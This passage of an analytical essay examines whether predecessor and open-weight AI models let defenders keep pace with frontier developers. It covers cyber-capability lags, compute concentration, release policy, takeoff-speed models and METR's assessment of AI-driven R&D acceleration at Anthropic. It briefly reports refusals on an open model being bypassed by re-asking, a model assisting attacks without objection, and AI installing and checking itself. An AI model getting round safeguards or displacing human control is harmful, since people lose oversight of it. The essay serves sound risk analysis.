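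Defenders faced such a delay with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted access to the model, and AISI observed its jump in cyber ability in April 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, according to Epoch AI. Even if Fable 5 was just as useful for security work, defenders without access to Mythos Preview had to wait 40 to 69 days, depending on the starting date in April. Anthropic's lead over them was longer, because it had the model before AISI tested it.

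Some defenders may have had a shorter wait. On 23 April, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5, the other model that made a large jump in AISI's tests. A customer who could use it for security work would have been without a comparable model for at most about three weeks that month. A defender who needed a private copy had to wait much longer. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that AISI's Andrew Strait warned in June that open-source models might be only five to seven months behind. Counting from April, a comparable open model would arrive between September and November, or later if open-weight developers found this jump harder to copy than earlier ones.

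Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports a more recent case, in which an unreleased version of Claude found a new way to approach some of the mathematics behind lattice-based cryptography. Two widely adopted encryption standards designed to withstand future quantum computers rely on this mathematics. Anthropic published the result on 30 November 2026, saying that the method did not break the standards in practice but made the company somewhat less confident in them over the long run.

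Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that discoveries by several AI companies affected encryption now in use. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reports that the companies had told the government privately. The NSA and two other agencies said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Outside experts who assessed Anthropic's method agreed that it was far from a usable attack. One said it would need an unrealistic amount of computing, and another said it didn't improve on known attacks against the adopted standards.

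The discoveries therefore gave nobody a decisive advantage, but a practical break in encryption could have. A company that found one with an unreleased model could read other people's messages while they still trusted their encryption. Those people's older models would help only if they could find the same flaw or detect its use, and their owners might have no reason to look.

Even defenders who have the same model may need years to act on what it finds. US federal agencies have until 2030 to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption, and the NSA admits that some equipment can't be fixed immediately. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. New encryption can't protect copies they already have. In cases like this, an AI developer with a lead of only a few weeks could find something that stays dangerous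 for years.

### The computers to run it on

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few people can run many copies. Ergo's listing gives one such model about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1,100 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital would need 14 of them just to hold one copy. Anthropic has computing capacity equal to 1.19 million H100s and could hold about 85,000 copies if it used its machines for nothing else.

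That figure for Anthropic comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much computing capacity five frontier developers were using in December 2025. Epoch AI converts all chips into the equivalent number of H100s.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
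| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

No developer had far more computing capacity than all the others, and the ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most. But the largest developers are increasing their lead over anyone whose capacity stays fixed, since OpenAI's grew about seventeenfold in two years. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

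Ownership of AI chips is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google owned the most. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, so a company with one of the best models may have to rent chips from a competitor. This gives chip owners some power over developers, but it is a weaker check on Google, which has both a frontier model and its own chips.

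Frontier developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing capacity, though Epoch AI expects they may take a much larger share within a few years. For now, organisations without chips can rent them or pay a service to run an open-weight model. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such service, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the daily volume OpenAI handled for outside developers in March.

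Running a single copy can also be very cheap. AISI calculated that one attempt at The Last Ones, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network, but a small organisation could afford to test its defences with it every day. Cost matters more when an organisation has to check thousands of systems or respond to an attacker running thousands of agents.

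Customers who rent access to AI models could lose it in a crisis, because the provider controls the computers. About half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 went to serving customers, and the rest to research and training. A company that wanted to win a race quickly could move the capacity that serves customers to its own work, which would immediately strengthen its own agents and weaken its customers' agents. Customers of a service that runs open-weight models could switch to another provider, if one had spare chips.

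Defenders also need staff and information about their own systems. To replace weak encryption, an organisation must find everywhere it uses encryption, then buy new equipment or change the software without interrupting its work. Chris Hickman, security chief at the software company Keyfactor, told Free Press Journal that organisations with few resources may struggle to do this fast enough. An AI system can help with the search, but only if somebody gives it access to the records and machines, and many of the organisations that most need help have nobody to do this.

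A hospital and a frontier developer could therefore be very unequal even with the same model. The developer has more copies, engineers who know the model well, and enough money to keep it running on a hard problem for months. The predecessor argument is strongest for large companies and rich governments, which can use an older model on a similar scale. Smaller organisations depend on them for protection, for example by repairing widely used software.

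### Release or restrict?

If developers and governments release powerful models widely, more people have the machines that the predecessor argument relies on, but so do criminals and hostile states. Restricting access means fewer people can misuse the models, but it gives those who have access more power over everyone else.

The best case for wide release starts from the predecessor argument, which depends on many independent parties holding the previous generation of models. A restricted model helps only the people its developer or government chooses, while anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it. Outside researchers can also examine it for faults, and AISI says some safety research requires access to the weights. Wide release also makes it harder for any developer to build a large private lead, because rivals can study and copy what it has released.

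The best argument for restriction is that releasing weights can't be undone. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this, and users can remove the safeguards that remain. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Kimi K3 helped to develop attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) raises the same concern about biological capabilities. Even if every government had the same AI, that might not protect anybody, since one group could release a pathogen long before everyone else had a vaccine.

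A developer can also sell access to a model while keeping the weights. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that anyone can use GPT-6.2 Astra for $20 a month, and that it surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. A huge number of people can therefore use a current model, and OpenAI can still block those who misuse it. But OpenAI also controls what users can ask and how long they keep access, so this does little to protect them from OpenAI or from a government that can give it orders.

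Another compromise is to give defenders the model first. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair weaknesses before others can exploit them freely. How much this helps depends on how long repairs take. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, a company that can fix its software in three months finishes in time, but one that needs nine is exposed for two to five months. Encryption that takes years to replace would be exposed for much longer.

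The same delay could widen the gap between large and small defenders. Banks and large software companies are likely to be among the first to get access, because many people depend on them and they have staff who can use the model. A small hospital may get nothing until the capability is public, when attackers can use it as well. Earlier access would help the hospital only if it had the computers and staff to use the model. Otherwise it needs somebody else to make the repairs. A developer that restricts its best model could make some of them by searching widely used software for flaws and sending the fixes to everyone.

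## What the argument implies for the speed of takeoff

Any head start helps defenders less if AI improves faster. People who accept the predecessor argument often expect a slow takeoff, in which that loss would hardly matter. If each new system is only a little better than the last, AI can't jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people can adapt at every step.

Small steps between AI systems don't imply a slow takeoff unless there is also reason to expect a long time between them. Ten steps of 20% each make a system about six times as capable. If those steps are spread over ten years, there is time between them to pass laws and train staff. If they take ten weeks, few people will have started using the third system before the tenth arrives.

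### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any extremely intelligent AI first. That version would have almost as much impact, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The better system would then arrive in a world that its predecessors had already transformed.

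Christiano also proposed a test: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Suppose output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 35% in four successive years and by 100% in the fifth. This takeoff is slow because output more than doubles in the first four years. If growth is instead 5%, 5%, 10% and 20% before the same final year, output rises by less than half in the first four years, and the takeoff is fast. Even a slow takeoff is much faster than growth at 3% a year, which takes more than 23 years to double world output.

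Christiano has given a slow takeoff a 70% chance. Kokotajlo gave it 30%, and only about 15% if world output is the measure.

Kokotajlo also looked for sudden accelerations of this kind in history, using longer periods in the same one-to-four ratio. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before that. But it had already doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so the case does not count. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, and this slump alone was nearly enough to make the late Middle Ages count as a "fast takeoff".

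World output is also an indirect measure of what AI can do, because companies may take years to adopt a system that is already very capable. Kokotajlo has argued that the chance to prevent a catastrophe could pass before output speeds up at all. The result of the test would then come too late for anyone to use.

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense means that AI has large effects before superintelligence arrives, so expecting one can sound like expecting AI to matter sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an online discussion of the essay. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects at a later date than people who expect a fast one.

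Yudkowsky mainly disputes the idea that a slightly worse system must have only slightly less impact. He argues that gradual changes in inputs can have abrupt effects. Our ancestors' brains changed gradually, but only humans reached the Moon. With slightly less uranium, the reaction in Fermi's reactor would have died out. Similarly, Opus 4.6 completed half the steps in AISI's simulated attack but never took over the network.

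A defender of Christiano could reply that thresholds in single tasks don't make the whole economy jump. If AI becomes able to do a thousand tasks, each quite suddenly but at a different time, its total impact can still grow smoothly. An abrupt takeoff requires one threshold to matter much more than the others. The most likely candidate is the point at which AI can do AI research.

### Tools that help to build better tools

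In debates in 2008 and, in person, in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much that threshold would matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the takeoff Hanson expected to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In those revolutions, many people invented many things over decades or centuries, and each invention made others possible, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

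Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he defines "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

For the predecessor argument, whether a takeoff is local matters as much as whether it is fast. If AI improved a hundredfold in a month but everyone got the improvements at once, people would have trouble keeping up, but no single project would pull ahead. If the improvements stayed inside one project, everyone else's machines could be obsolete by the end of the month.

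In Hanson's favour, the philosopher Magnus Vinding points out that people have always used their newest tools to build the next ones. Blacksmiths made their own hammers, and engineers design computer chips on computers. An AI that helps to build a better AI would continue this very old process, which has not so far produced sudden, explosive growth from a single workshop.

But past tools left an essential part of the work to people. A better chip made chip designers more productive but did not create new designers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. If AI could do all the research, the supply of researchers would grow with the technology. Vinding's history shows that tools can improve tools without causing an explosion,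 but it contains no case in which the tools did all the work.

### When progress speeds itself up

Economists have a simple model for asking what would happen next. Applied to AI software, it is

*growth rate of A = c × A^(−b) × R^p*

*A* is the capability of the software on given hardware. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by how little computing power developers need to train a model to a certain level. By one such measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. *R* is research input, meaning the work of people and AI systems and the computers they use for experiments. The constant *c* sets the overall pace.

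The exponent *p* measures how strongly the growth rate responds to more research. Doubling the research doubles the growth rate if *p* is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if *p* is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.5, the growth rate from the same research effort falls by about 30% each time *A* doubles. Bostrom's recalcitrance plays a similar role in his equation.

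With a fixed number of human researchers, *R* stays the same, and growth slows whenever *b* is above zero. But if AI does all the research and doubling its capability doubles the research, *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A^(p−b)*, so it rises if *p* is greater than *b* and falls if *p* is smaller.

The table gives the number of months each doubling of capability takes if the first takes a year.

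| Doubling | *p* = 0.4, *b* = 0.6 | *p* = *b* | *p* = 0.6, *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Third | 15.8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Fifth | 20.9 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Tenth | 41.8 | 12 | 3.4 |

AI does all the research in every column, so full automation does not by itself produce an explosion, though Good assumed it would. In the last column, capability would become infinite in less than eight years, so something outside the formula would have to stop it earlier. Even there, the second doubling comes only about seven weeks sooner than it would at a constant pace. An outside observer might not notice the acceleration for years.

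*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a *reproduction number*, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder. Suppose developers make a model 1% better. If the number is 0.9, this leads to a further 0.9% in the next development cycle, then 0.81%, and the total gain levels off at about 10%. If the number is 1.05, the gains keep growing without limit, but after ten cycles a single cycle still adds only 1.6%. AI could therefore pass the threshold of 1 before anyone sees faster progress. Progress may also be fast below the threshold for another reason, such as more chips.

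### Limited computers and slow experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Suppose AI labour and experimental computing contribute equally, so that research input *R* is the product of their square roots. If capability doubles while the stock of computers stays fixed, *R* rises by only 41%. The exponent changes from *p* − *b* to *p*/2 − *b*. With the values that led to an explosion in the table, *p* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the exponent is now −0.1, so progress slows and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

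Takeoff could be slower if labour and computing can't replace each other at all. Suppose a project takes four weeks of planning and analysis and four weeks of waiting for a training run. AI that plans ten times as fast would cut the eight weeks to 4.4, and even AI that plans instantly would leave the four-week wait. Researchers can save some of that time by running smaller experiments or several at once, and by planning better to avoid useless ones. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in large training runs. If the same is true of future improvements, developers will need more computers to benefit from them.

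AI may also speed up only part of the work. If the programs that run on a chip already use half its capacity, research can at most double their efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test and progress then slows until somebody improves the rest.

Money can relieve a shortage of computers. A better model earns more, so the developer buys more chips, which help it build the next model. In 2026 Davidson and three co-authors worked out how such economic loops combine with the software loop. On a scale where 1 is enough to sustain an acceleration, a software loop of 0.7, for example, would be too weak alone, but adding an economic loop of 0.4 would bring the total to 1.1. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, however, so this kind of acceleration would be slower, and more people would see it coming.

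### Estimates of the feedback

Davidson had earlier modelled takeoff based on the growth of computing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected clearly superhuman systems within another year. Although each step is small, the post compares the result to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

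Researchers have since tried to measure the software loop directly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies by Erdil and co-authors (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025) indicate that past software discoveries have not sped up new ones enough to sustain an acceleration. Sustaining one would require the additional feedback loop in which AI does research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether labour can replace experimental computing in AI research, but their results were inconclusive, so the square-root example above could be too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough.

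In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures. Each year, algorithms had become about three times as efficient, and the number of researchers and the computing for experiments had also roughly tripled. In the model, *p* and *b* are therefore about equal, so any acceleration depends on how much research effort a better AI model adds.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each additional point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

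Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual productivity gain per point at 9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had not clearly made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview. A 9% gain for each of those 16 points compounds to about a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

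The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a recent estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure in the same formula and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the observed 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research input has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of it achieves less and the threshold is higher.

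The futurist Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion the same month in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself, let alone run away. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, less than a doubling would be enough to sustain it. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons, including that AI automates only short stretches of research and that continued progress requires exponentially more computing and money. It also reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last.

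Progress can be fast despite rising costs as long as somebody pays them. Noahpinion also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good. There, enormous persistence turned up many results that people had missed. If he is right, a forecast based on how slowly AI took over research in the past will be too low.

A feedback loop strong enough to speed up AI research might still do little for other abilities. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the common inference that general superintelligence would follow soon after AI research is automated. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility in their model by separating the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. It is easy to check whether code runs faster, but not whether a legal strategy or foreign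 policy is good. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, because success at hacking is also easy to check.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Before better evidence on the loop arrived in November, Anthropic's own estimates had been below a twofold acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in the one for a Haiku model.

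Anthropic also let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff for 11 weeks. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

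METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI.

The acceleration is hard to see from outside. thezvi concedes that anyone who looks only at released models can argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one step up with Mythos. Naam saw no acceleration in September either. METR could include unreleased Anthropic models, and its estimate depends partly on them. Steady improvement in public scores therefore doesn't rule out faster improvement inside a company.

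METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Researchers at Anthropic mostly used AI as an assistant, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

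Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% a point, research effort doubles over five points on the index. If the internal model was less than five points better than Mythos 5, these reports would put the loop above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. But METR treats the reports as very weak evidence. They come from informal polls, and a researcher who codes twice as fast does not get twice as much research done if experiments still have to wait for computers.

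An intelligence explosion would have to keep accelerating without added people or computers. Anthropic added both over the period in which the pace doubled, so the doubling does not yet show an explosion. An assistant that doubled the speed of research once and then brought no further gains would also produce METR's figure. Continued acceleration depends on whether each new model speeds up research by more than the last. The Indian Express reports that METR thinks AI's contribution is growing.

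METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. The acceleration would stop compounding, though, if ideas got harder to find faster than AI added research effort, or if a shortage of computers held up experiments.

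Cotra also thinks Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the threshold Anthropic meant as an early warning.

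Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but the leading company is still keeping the causes of its acceleration from its followers, which is how Kokotajlo expected a leader to preserve its lead.

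### A four-month lag in a faster world

As with Kokotajlo's two cars, followers can fall further behind when progress speeds up without taking any longer to catch up. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is

*capability ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)*

With a lag of four months and a doubling time of seven months, the ratio is 2^(4/7), or about 1.5. The table also includes lags of seven weeks and a year. Seven weeks is the median time a model has recently spent at the top of Epoch AI's index, and a year is typical of an organisation that is slow to upgrade.

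| Follower's lag | Capability doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 8 | 4,096 |

A twofold acceleration of the kind METR estimates would cut the doubling time from seven months to three and a half. A leader four months ahead would then have 2.2 times its followers' capability, up from 1.5 times. That is still a modest gap, and it might make little difference in a field with little room for improvement. If capability doubled every month, the same four-month lag would leave followers with one-sixteenth of the leader's capability, even though each step would still be only a doubling.

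The gap need not widen if followers speed up too. Even if capability doubles every month, the leader is only twice as capable as a follower that has cut its lag from four months to one. Open-weight developers might shorten their lag this much if their own models do more of their research and they can still learn from the leader. This is harder if the leader keeps its methods secret, or if its AI systems improve mainly because it has more computers to run them on.

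Most users also depend on things that AI research does not speed up. A hospital may need nine months to test a new system, train its staff and get approval. Over those nine months, the best available system becomes about 2.4 times as capable if capability doubles every seven months, and 512 times as capable if it doubles every month. The hospital could save time by letting the AI install and check itself, but it would give up the human control that the delay was meant to protect.

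Unreleased models lengthen the lag further. The Indian Express reports that METR learned of three recent ones at Anthropic that finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October. When METR published its assessment, Anthropic's staff could use all three models, which nobody outside the company had.
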